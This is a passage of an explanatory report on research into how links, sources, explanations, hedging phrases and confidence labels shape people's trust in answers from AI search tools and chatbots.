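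Li and Aral (2025) found a similar result in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a randomised experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. This makes the sourcing problems in 31% of the broadcasters' answers more serious, since a reader is likely to take a bad link as a reason to believe the claim.

Sources can also help. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people relied on it less if it gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. These participants had to commit to an answer, which may have given them more reason to read the sources than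 people had in Li and Aral's study, which measured how much they trusted a result and would share it. A user with money or health at stake may behave more like the participants who had to commit to an answer.

Statements of doubt have clearer effects, but the effects depend on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

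A label that lowers trust in every answer does the same harm as a check with a high false alarm rate. When Li and Aral highlighted parts of an answer to show how confident the model was, people became less willing to trust and share the information, even when the highlighting indicated high confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people usually overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

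That works only if the model's confidence at least somewhat reflects whether its answer is right, and if doubtful answers get a different message from solid ones. A general disclaimer like United's, that the bot's information may not always be complete, applies equally to every answer, so it gave the customer with the $200 credit no particular reason to doubt the answer "five years".
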